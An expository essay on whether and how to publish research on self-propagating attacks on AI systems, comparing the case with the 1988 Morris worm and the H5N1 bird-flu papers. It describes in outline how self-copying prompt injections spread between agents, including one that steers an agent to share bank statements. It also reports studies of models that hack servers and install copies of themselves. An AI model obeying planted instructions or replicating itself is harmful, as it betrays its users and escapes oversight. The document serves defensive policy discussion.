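# Publication norms for demonstrating self-propagating attacks on AI systems

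## Attacks that spread between AI systems, and the question of publishing them

A self-propagating attack on AI systems causes each system it reaches to pass it on, with no further action by the attacker. Researchers have been building such attacks in contained tests since 2024 to find out whether they work and what might stop them. Every group that succeeds must decide how much to publish. A full account lets other researchers check the result and companies fix their products, but it may also help someone launch the attack for real.

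Research like this, which has a legitimate purpose but whose results could also do harm, is usually called dual-use research. Biologists argued in 2011 and 2012 over whether two laboratories should publish their work on H5N1 bird flu, and computer scientists had a smaller version of the argument as early as 1988.

### Agents and prompt injection

A chatbot only answers in text, while an agent is an AI model that can also act through tools such as email, files or a command line. To do its work, an agent has to read a lot of material that its user did not write, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. The model receives all of this as text, alongside the user's request.

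Prompt injection exploits that mixture. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. In one OpenAI example, a user gives an agent access to email for a task, and the planted text directs the agent to find bank statements and share them with the attacker. The company trains its models to ignore such instructions and adds further safeguards, but it still calls resistance to these attacks "a hard, open problem". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that by 2026 the successful attacks looked less like crude commands and more like the manipulation a con artist uses on people.

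An ordinary prompt injection affects only the agent that reads it, but one that leads the agent to copy the planted instructions into its own messages or files also exposes the next agent that opens them. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its internal testing system had found injections of this kind among simulated agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reported that the agents copied the text into their own emails and files, and that the company saw no effect outside the simulation.

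### The worm of 1988

*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) defines a worm as a program that can run by itself and send a fully working version of itself to other machines, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program. The word "worm" now also covers text that acts on AI agents, if it copies itself from one system to another.

Spafford was writing about the first worm to cause serious trouble on the internet. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that broke into computers running certain versions of the Unix operating system, copied itself onto them and spread to others. It destroyed no files, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until many slowed to a crawl and some failed. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) gives the usual estimate, that within 24 hours the worm hit about 6,000 of the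 60,000 computers then online. That estimate rests on a guess. Staff at MIT told a television crew that 10 percent of the computers on their own campus were infected, a figure Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, admit was "a pure guess", and reporters applied that rate to the whole network. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, put the share at under 5 percent, which would be fewer than 3,000 computers.

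Nobody could recall the worm once it was spreading. Spafford found no mechanism in its code to halt it. Morris, alarmed, asked a friend to post an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it, but the message sat on an overloaded relay for 20 hours and took another six to reach MIT. Researchers at Berkeley worked out stopgap measures in less than 12 hours, but many sites did not receive them because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Network monitors were still logging infection attempts in early December.

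People then argued about what to publish. Several teams had by now decompiled the worm, meaning they had reconstructed readable source code from the running program, and other people wanted copies. The MIT team chose to explain how the worm worked but keep the source private. Eichin and Rochlis justify this choice by arguing that writing a new worm from a description of the algorithms takes far more knowledge than adding a destructive line to finished source code and recompiling it. The experts at a meeting in Baltimore on 8 November, called by the US government's National Computer Security Center, also agreed not to hand out their reconstructions.

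The agreement began to fail almost at once. On 9 November a member of Purdue's staff offered a mailing list a disassembled copy of the program, which was much rawer than a decompiled version. Officials from the Center called people at Purdue, the matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the officials had focused on the wrong thing, since any infected site could easily produce the same disassembly. By 8 December Spafford knew of at least eleven decompiled versions and was sure that ten times as many existed or were being made. He called the policy well-intended but "only as a delaying tactic", and he pointed out that system administrators and software vendors had a legitimate reason to see the code, because they wanted to be sure they had closed every hole. His own report described the program in detail and included the repairs, but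 it contained almost no source code. Donn Seeley opened his analysis, *A Tour of the Worm*, with a warning about the fine line between helping administrators and "providing a cookbook for bad guys".

The 1988 worm had already copied itself to thousands of machines before anyone debated secrecy, so withholding its source could delay misuse by only weeks. When researchers build an attack in isolation, however, they hold the only copy, and withholding it can delay misuse until somebody else builds the same thing.

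### Three things called "AI worms"

Journalists, and some researchers, use the phrase "AI worm" for three different things, and the repairs for one do little against the others.

**Self-copying prompts** are text that spreads from agent to agent by prompt injection. Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built the example that made the idea famous, Morris II, which is named after the 1988 worm. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* introduced it to IBM's readers. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a later self-copying prompt on a widely used agent platform in an isolated testbed, where it succeeded in 63 percent of trials.

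**AI-driven worms** are traditional malware in that they break into computers over a network, but an AI model chooses how to attack each machine, whereas the 1988 worm carried a fixed set of methods. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one at the University of Toronto and ran it on an isolated network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* called it much the same name that Elgan had used for Morris II. The Hacker News (2026) was more careful, noting that the language model is the worm's "attack engine" and that its targets are ordinary network machines.

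**Self-replicating models** copy their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto a new computer and start running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, reports that models broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and installed working copies of themselves. The best open-weight model tested (one whose weights anyone can download and run) succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Air and colleagues call self-copying prompts "a different threat model", but they too use the term "AI worms" when discussing people who deploy self-replicating agents on purpose.

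The categories overlap a little. The Toronto worm installs a copy of its language model on any captured machine powerful enough to run it, so it replicates a model as well as a program. But only self-copying prompts are strictly attacks on AI systems. They work because an AI agent can mistake planted text for its user's wishes, and the only fix is to change agents or what they are allowed to do. The other two kinds of attack get in through weak passwords, unpatched software and similar flaws, so they can also compromise a server that runs no AI.

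AI-driven worms and self-replicating models still belong in a discussion of publication, partly because researchers studying them have faced the same choice and decided differently. Guan and colleagues withheld their code, while Air and colleagues put their code, prompts and set-up scripts online. Both groups also worked with open-weight models, which their makers cannot recall or monitor, making this the hardest setting for any policy that relies on undoing a mistake. Guan and colleagues call for shared standards on what to redact and whom to give access, and suggest drawing them from biosecurity review and software security's disclosure practices.

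### The layers of a publication

In 1988, Spafford published a description of the worm and repairs without its source code. Researchers have options between publishing an attack in full and suppressing it, because they can release each part of a study at a different time or to different people.

| Layer | What it contains | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | The bare fact that the attack works | Decide whether to prepare |
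| The measurements | Success rates, speed, number of systems reached, test conditions | Judge how urgent the threat is |
| The general method | The kind of weakness involved and the principle of the attack | Look for the same weakness in their own systems |
| The enabling details | Information that would let a reader carry out the attack | Repeat the experiment and catch errors in it |
| The working code | A proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration that the attack is possible | Test a repair against the actual attack |
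| The test environment | The simulated network or set of agents, and the containment that keeps the experiment inside it | Try out defences safely |
| The defences | Patches, safer settings, signs of infection | Protect systems straight away |

In this scheme, redaction means publishing a study without its enabling details and, normally, without its working code. Guan and colleagues redacted their agent's design and tools, and promised to release the test environment and a description of their containment measures.

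Two of the boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. One is between the general method and the enabling details. The MIT team could base its policy on the work needed to turn a description into a program, but AI models have greatly reduced that work. The Toronto worm used published advisories to attack through three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. The other boundary sets defences apart as safe to release, but the Toronto result means they are not wholly safe. An advisory protects those who act on it quickly, but it also helps attackers target everyone else.

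The other weak boundary is between the enabling details and the code. Someone who knows the details of a conventional worm must still write and debug a program, but a self-copying prompt is just text, so anyone who prints its exact wording has released the attack. A rule that bans "code" but allows "examples" would permit this.

### The dilemma

Defenders need the details of an attack as well as the finding that it works. Earlier evaluations had judged small open-weight models too weak to pose a serious cyber threat, and a bare announcement from Toronto that those evaluations were wrong would have given nobody a reason to change course. The measurements give defenders a reason by showing that the worm copied itself to about 62 percent of a 33-machine network, on average, over seven days. Every machine on that network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, so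 the worm would probably spread less on a network with internal barriers. Defenders also need the attack itself to test their repairs. A developer who has only a description can train a model to resist something similar, but won't know whether the original attack still works.

The counterargument is that spreading changes the harm. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of new cases each case causes. Here, R is the average number of new systems each infected system infects. Starting from one infected system, the nth generation contains about Rⁿ new infections. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average total of 1/(1 − R) systems, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 2, the tenth generation alone contains about 1,024 new infections, and growth stops only when vulnerable systems run short or somebody intervenes.

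R depends on how many other systems each infected system contacts, as well as on the attack's success rate in the laboratory. At the 63 percent success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, R is 0.63 if each infected agent passes the text to one other agent, and 1.26 if it passes the text to two. So the same published attack could die out in 2026 and spread a year later, only because more people have connected agents to their inboxes. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler expects attackers to wait for that to happen. Even a partial defence can end an outbreak if it brings R below 1.

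These attacks can harm people who have no connection to the system first attacked or to the researchers, and it may not be possible to stop them centrally. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm has no single point of control, and Air and colleagues note that stopping a self-replicating agent means disabling every copy. Self-copying prompts are somewhat easier to stop when the agents run on a company's own servers, because the company can retrain or filter its model for all its users at once. Agents built on downloaded models would not get that update and could still encounter the prompts in old emails and files.

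Researchers can release withheld material later but cannot take back what they have published, which favours caution. However, waiting does harm if attackers are already at work. On their laboratory's page about the worm, Guan and colleagues argue that criminals and states are probably doing similar research and that keeping the findings secret "would be unethical". This is a good argument for releasing the finding, the measurements and the defences, but a much weaker one for releasing the code. A capable group already building its own worm gains little from someone else's, and the code most helps people who could not have built one.

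## The dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011–2012

By the autumn of 2011, two teams of flu researchers had each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, and both wanted to publish a full account. The dispute over publication lasted about nine months and involved the US and Dutch governments, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

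H5N1 rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections had died. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go undiagnosed. Two teams of virologists wanted to know whether the virus could become able to spread between people, and they used ferrets because flu behaves similarly in ferrets and humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. The US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded both projects.

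### The first advice: publish the finding, withhold the method

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a manuscript to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. On 12 October copies of both began to reach members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with instructions to destroy them after review. The US government set up this committee of outside experts after the anthrax letters of 2001. It could give advice but not forbid publication.

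Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes the board's five and a half weeks of deliberation, which took hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions of both papers but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never before recommended restricting publication. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, a decision that its acting chair, Paul Keim, later partly regretted.

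The government accepted the advice and announced it on 20 December. The board's members explained in an essay, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that they were unanimous and that the harm from full publication "exceeded the benefits". Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was uncomfortable with redaction at first but changed his mind because the experiments looked too easy to repeat. Another member, the public health researcher Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were out.

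Keim told CIDRAP News that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had, but that he hoped withholding them would give vaccine and drug developers a head start (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011). Spafford had likewise seen withholding the source code of the 1988 worm only as a way to gain time.

Neither journal agreed outright. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response would depend on a written government plan for giving the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, also wanted researchers to have the full details. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The board had proposed redacting the papers for the public while giving experts access to the full details, but the government was still only "working to establish" that access.

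### The pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu spread better among mammals, and on any experiments with H5N1 viruses that already did so. The board had instead discussed a pause in publishing such results. The journals held the two papers back voluntarily. The researchers later extended their research pause, which lasted until January 2013.

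The WHO also worried that a quarrel about American secrecy would damage a 2011 agreement that had taken years of difficult negotiation. Countries where H5N1 circulates send virus samples to foreign laboratories, and under the agreement they expect to share in the benefits of the research.

The World Health Organization invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of affected countries. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable" in this case. Nobody had a working system for restricting access, and national and international law made it hard to build one quickly. Some participants added that competent scientists could work out the missing parts, since neither team had used novel techniques. The group preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory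 safety and a campaign to explain the work to the public.

The Geneva meeting is good evidence that redaction was impractical at short notice, but weaker evidence that publication was safe. Most participants were academic flu researchers, their preference was explicitly "from a public health perspective", and the WHO had asked them to find practical solutions without debating the wider concerns.

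### How dangerous was Fouchier's virus?

At a public meeting in Washington on 29 February, Fouchier said that his virus had killed none of the ferrets that caught it through the air, though many people following the dispute believed it had. He also said his data suggested that it spread poorly. NIH announced at the meeting that it would ask the board to convene again.

In *Science versus Spin*, Sandman (2012) compared this with earlier accounts. *New Scientist* had reported after the Malta conference that the airborne virus killed ferrets, and ABC News had reported in January that all 40 exposed animals died. Fouchier had told *Science* in November that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said the new account was "not what was in the paper" he reviewed. Fouchier replied that the press had misquoted him and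 that his original manuscript already described the airborne infections as non-fatal.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because the original manuscript is not public and nobody has a transcript of the Malta talk. Part of Sandman's evidence is that neither Fouchier nor his institution corrected the reports, which is suggestive but not proof. In either version, at least one reviewer misunderstood a central result for months. A board can make that kind of mistake when it reads a manuscript without questioning its authors. A board reviewing a study of an AI attack can do the same if it has to guess how realistic the test network was.

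### The board's test and the March vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence, and they reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the test they applied. The board supports unrestricted communication of research unless one of two conditions holds:

- someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety; or
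- the risks of misuse are so great that no amount of potential benefit could justify them.

This is a higher bar for secrecy than the one the board described in January, which required only that the expected harm exceed the expected benefit. Under the March wording, a paper whose risks somewhat outweigh its benefits should still appear in full unless the danger is direct and near-term, or overwhelming. It isn't clear that the board meant to change its standard. In its public statement, quoted in CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), the board attributed the new advice to information that had altered its "risk-benefit calculation".

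All 18 voting members present favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, but they split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Kawaoka had worked with less virulent strains, and even the members most worried about Fouchier's paper thought Kawaoka's gave less direct help to anyone planning harm.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | The 12 in favour of publishing | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Does it enable misuse in the near term? | It does not appear to | Yes, "immediately and directly" |
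| What can the virus do? | It does not appear to combine high pathogenicity with airborne spread between ferrets | It spreads through the air and appears as pathogenic as its parent strain |
| Will the data help public health? | They may improve surveillance, risk assessment and decisions about vaccines | Probably not soon: surveillance is too slow to catch such a virus in time, and the laboratory mutations may not be the ones that matter in nature |
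| How does international cooperation bear on it? | Withholding the data could damage preparations for a pandemic | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of sharing are unlikely to arrive in full soon |

The two groups accepted the same test and disagreed mainly about whether this virus was both deadly and transmissible. The experiments could not settle this because, according to the Geneva report, both studies set out to show that airborne spread was possible, and neither team had designed its study to measure how pathogenic or transmissible the viruses were. Keim said that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about this. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against, had seen no new data to convince him that the virus was any less virulent than its parent, and he felt he had too little time to assess results that had not been peer reviewed.

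The majority asked Fouchier to add scientific clarifications to his manuscript before publication and to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to make a virus with both dangerous properties. The board was still willing to withhold enabling details, but a majority now thought this manuscript did not contain them.

### Why the advice changed

Between November and March, both teams revised their manuscripts to explain the public health benefits and the safety precautions more fully, and Fouchier's team made clear that the airborne infections had not been fatal. This lowered the majority's estimate of the risk.

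The estimated benefit also rose when the board heard unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the field. The data suggested that knowing the relevant mutations could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain. The public could not check this evidence when the board voted, but Fouchier told reporters that some of it would appear in his revised paper and some in a separate study (CIDRAP News, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, 2012).

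The members had also learned more about the drawbacks of redaction. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, thought the United States was keeping useful health information to itself. The NIH director, Francis Collins, warned the board that this could endanger the agreement on sharing viruses. He also told them that a system of selective release couldn't be set up quickly because of export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws.

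This left the board to choose between full publication and none, so the 12 to 6 vote does not mean that two-thirds of the members preferred full publication to redaction. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still rather have published the papers with controlled access to some of the data. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes another member, Ken Berns, as saying that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job. The lack of a middle option limits the vote's value as a precedent for releasing the code of an AI worm.

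### The Dutch export licence

On 20 April 2012, Francis Collins accepted the board's recommendations on behalf of NIH and the US health department (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*, 2012). This removed the American obstacle to publishing both papers. Kawaoka's paper could now go ahead, but Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, where the government had begun to treat his manuscript as an export.

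The European Union restricts exports of dual-use technology, including technical information sent by email, and its control list names highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. *Science* is an American journal, so Dutch officials decided that Fouchier needed an export licence to submit his paper. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, notes that no European government had applied these rules to a scientific manuscript before. A deliberate or severely negligent breach carried up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, explains that the American dispute had surprised the Dutch government, which saw the licence as the only instrument it had.

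Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without a licence. After officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April, he applied for one under protest, and the minister responsible granted it on 27 April. The minister's reasons included the US board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). The board's vote had been divided. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June.

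Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the permit requirement in court. The rules exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It found that the study went beyond known methods, and that *Science*'s willingness to publish the study was a further sign that the findings were new. It also ruled that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic. In June 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam declined to rule on either exemption because Fouchier had received his licence and so had no remaining legal interest in the case. Van der Bruggen concluded two months later that the legal basis for licensing publications was still unclear.

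The first of those arguments is familiar. A researcher who wants to publish may tell critics that the methods are already public and tell a journal that the work is new. Both can be true if the finding is new and the methods are routine, but then the researcher should be able to publish the finding without the methods and lose little. The same reply applies to AI researchers who defend a release by saying that attackers already know everything in it.

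Enemark notes that export control also gave the Dutch government only two options. It could refuse a licence, which amounted to censorship, or allow full publication. The American board had reached the same two options. Enemark proposed a third, a permit to send the findings to named recipients.

### The case against redaction

Many scientists called the first recommendation censorship. Keim answered that it was "a request to postpone" publication while a wider discussion took place. He was right under US law, because the journals could have ignored the advice and the scientists could have put their papers online. Sandman, who was no defender of Fouchier, thought this view understated the pressure on a researcher whose career depends on journals and government grants. The charge of censorship was stronger in the Netherlands, where publishing without a licence could have been a crime.

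Other critics thought redaction would not work. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had argued that nobody should have funded the experiments, but he considered full publication the practical outcome because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. American policy also made redaction difficult. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research is either open or classified, with nothing in between. The government could hardly classify work that two universities had done in the open.

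Fouchier and two colleagues argued that people with bad intentions did not need their manuscript, because methods for making similar viruses were already in print. Enemark has a good answer, which is that a paper collects scattered information and explains it clearly, reducing the time and skill a reader needs even if every piece was already available. He also gives the best reason for discounting the danger, which is that readers can fail to follow biological instructions correctly, and much of the know-how behind a weapons programme is not conveyed in writing.

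That second consideration applies poorly to attacks on AI systems. A finished program or self-copying prompt can be used without the laboratory and trained staff that someone with a flu paper still needs. Keeping methods secret may therefore delay misuse longer for AI than it did for flu.

### The case against the reversal

On 12 April Osterholm, who had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, sent NIH a long letter that soon leaked. He charged that officials had designed the March meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". He wrote that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and would be affected by the decision, and that nobody from front-line surveillance had come to say whether the data would be useful there. He also said the classified security briefing was among the most incomplete he had ever heard. CIDRAP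 News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) set out his complaints and disclosed that he directed the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, replied point by point. She said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda but sent no comments and suggested no additional experts, and that officials from the WHO and the US agriculture department had covered surveillance. She added that many members had told her the security briefing was "thorough and helpful". According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she also denied that the board had reversed itself, saying it had considered revised manuscripts and new data.

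Her reply is persuasive about the agenda but less so about independence. She said the board's own members were impartial experts, in answer to the complaint that no disinterested expert had assessed how easily others could repeat the experiments. But NIH ran the board, funded some of its members and had funded both studies. Imperiale admitted it had crossed his mind that a vote against publication might affect his own funding, but said he followed his conscience in voting for both papers. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". This doesn't prove that anyone voted out of fear or self-interest, but it shows why it is awkward for a funder to run a review of work it has paid for. An AI company that reviews its own researchers' attacks is in a similar position.

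Another complaint was that the decision hardly mattered by March. Fouchier had described his work at a conference six months earlier, and journal reviewers, board members and the Geneva group had already seen the manuscripts. Osterholm argued that the board had only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", since the same line of research would soon produce results that raised the same problem.

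Keim had always answered the first of these points by saying that delay was worth having in itself. Kawaoka's paper appeared about five months after the board first advised redaction, and Fouchier's about seven months after. That was long enough to correct a serious misunderstanding about the virus and to explain the benefits better, but it was very little time to prepare vaccines, and Keim himself doubted that existing vaccines and drugs could stop a pandemic. A software company can sometimes repair a product in a few weeks, so delaying publication of an attack on an AI system by the same amount could be much more useful, provided somebody can make the repair.

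### Late review, and no way to share the details

The majority and the minority agreed on two failures that had little to do with either manuscript. One was that the review came too late. NSABB wrote that institutions should identify dual-use problems early in the research process, not after the experiments, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". By the time the board saw these papers, the viruses existed and Fouchier had announced his result, so the board could only decide on the wording.

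The risks of such research could have been addressed earlier. A 2004 report from the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and Keim counted at least two of them in the H5N1 work. An NIH panel encouraged this type of research in 2006 and paid close attention to laboratory safety, but the virologist Robert Webster, a member, recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". In 2007 the board recommended that researchers and their institutions report dual-use risks at the start of a project, but the government largely failed to act because scientists resisted cumbersome new rules. The United States did not issue a policy requiring earlier review until 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had been among the six dissenters, wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to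 oversee such research.

The other failure was the lack of a safe way to share the withheld details. NSABB described a "pressing need" for a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate use for them. It urged the government to build one quickly because it expected more results "in the very near future" that should not be widely distributed. The Geneva participants had already listed the questions that anyone building such a system would have to settle: who qualifies for access, which organisation decides, how to send the information, and whether it would stay confidential once dozens of laboratories in different countries had it. They had also raised liability.

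The government had promised in December 2011 to create such a system, and in late April 2012 Patterson still described it as a continuing effort. Both journals had made their cooperation conditional on it, and the board's first recommendation made little sense without it. People who later tried to set up controlled access, in biology and in AI, have had to answer the same questions.

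## How biological research has been reviewed since 2012

Since the H5N1 dispute, American officials have tried to review research when scientists apply for funding rather than after they finish the manuscript. They have rewritten the rules several times, most recently in the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which the United States Government (2026) approved on 20 July 2026 and has only partly put into effect.

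### From proposal to decision

The July policy deals mainly with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. Much of this work is routine, such as adapting flu strains to grow in eggs so that manufacturers can make the annual vaccine. But the policy bans federal funding for a subset it labels dangerous. An experiment belongs to that subset if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

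- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules;
- disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
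- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must decide whether the project could have one of these results and attest to the answer in writing. A result counts if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. If the project may qualify, the researcher takes it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The researcher and the committee write a first analysis of the risks and benefits, and a designated official at the university certifies the application.

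Then the funding agency checks the researcher's answer. If it still wants to fund a flagged project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and sends both to an independent body that serves the whole government. That body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency, and the agency then decides whether to fund the project.

The agency can refuse to fund the experiment or insist on changes to it. It can also require tighter cybersecurity, limits on who enters the laboratory, controls on how the team shares information, and a warning to journal publishers before the team submits a manuscript. However, researchers cannot use these safeguards to justify an experiment that meets the definition of dangerous, and must alter it until it no longer does.

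After the work begins, the university committee checks it at least once a year. A researcher whose project unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report the problem can cost the researcher and the university their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Fouchier's project would have triggered this process before he made anything, because he set out to make a virus spread through the air. The policy would also bar federal funding for reconstructing the 1918 flu virus.

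Universities still have some freedom to choose their reviewers. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), written six months before the July policy, draws its committee from the university's biosafety committee but leaves out the members who represent the local community. That policy encourages universities to include such people. The Texas committee answers to the university's vice president for research, so it faces some of the same problems with independence that NIH faced when it ran a review of studies it had funded.

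### The rules from 2012 to 2026

| Policy | What triggered review | Who reviewed the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy, extended to institutions in 2014 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, used in one of seven kinds of experiment | The funding agency and, from 2015, the researcher's institution |
| 2014 funding pause | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful | NIH, which decided which projects had to stop |
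| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | The health department, if the funding agency referred the project |
| 2024 combined policy | A longer list of agents, plus a separate category for pathogens with pandemic potential | The institution and funding agency, with departmental review for the second category |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the experiment could have one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences | The institution, the funding agency and the new independent body |

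The 2012 policy came closest to dealing with publication. An agency could ask for a different experimental design or a plan for communicating the results responsibly. If those measures left too much risk, it could classify the work, withdraw its funding, or ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily.

A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but it misses whatever its authors leave out. This one included highly pathogenic bird flu and omitted the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. In the autumn of 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments on all three while it reconsidered the rules, as GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) recounts. (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

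During the pause, an ad hoc group of NIH scientists decided whether it applied to individual projects. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the group privately discussed whether a proposal for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that criticizes this research, so its reading of the emails is not neutral. Still, informal vetting by the funder's own staff is a weak safeguard, even if they judged this project correctly.

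Under the 2017 framework, which ended the pause, the health department formally reviewed only projects that a funding agency referred to it. It had reviewed three by early 2023. That January, GAO's report on the framework, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), recommended that the department adopt standard terms so that agencies would consistently identify proposals to refer. The department had not adopted them as of December 2025.

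The government combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules in 2024 and planned to apply the new version from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH told grant holders in June that it would terminate support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

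### What is in force in late 2026

The July policy replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents, and its funding ban applies across the federal government, but the process for clearing borderline projects appears to be incomplete. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the independent review body. They had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities, though another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days for their guidance. The government does not appear to have announced the review body or the guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees.

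NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every project flagged in 2025 on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place. As far as anyone outside government can tell, researchers therefore have no working way to show that the prohibition doesn't cover their project.

### Does the advisory board still function?

The NSABB, which split over Fouchier's paper in 2012, still has a basis in law, which Congress strengthened in December 2022 with a statute directing the health secretary to establish the board. But the U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* limits the board to providing "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" to federal agencies. This limited role was intended from the start. Miller's *New US board for biosecurity* described a voluntary system of guidelines, with no punishment for ignoring them.

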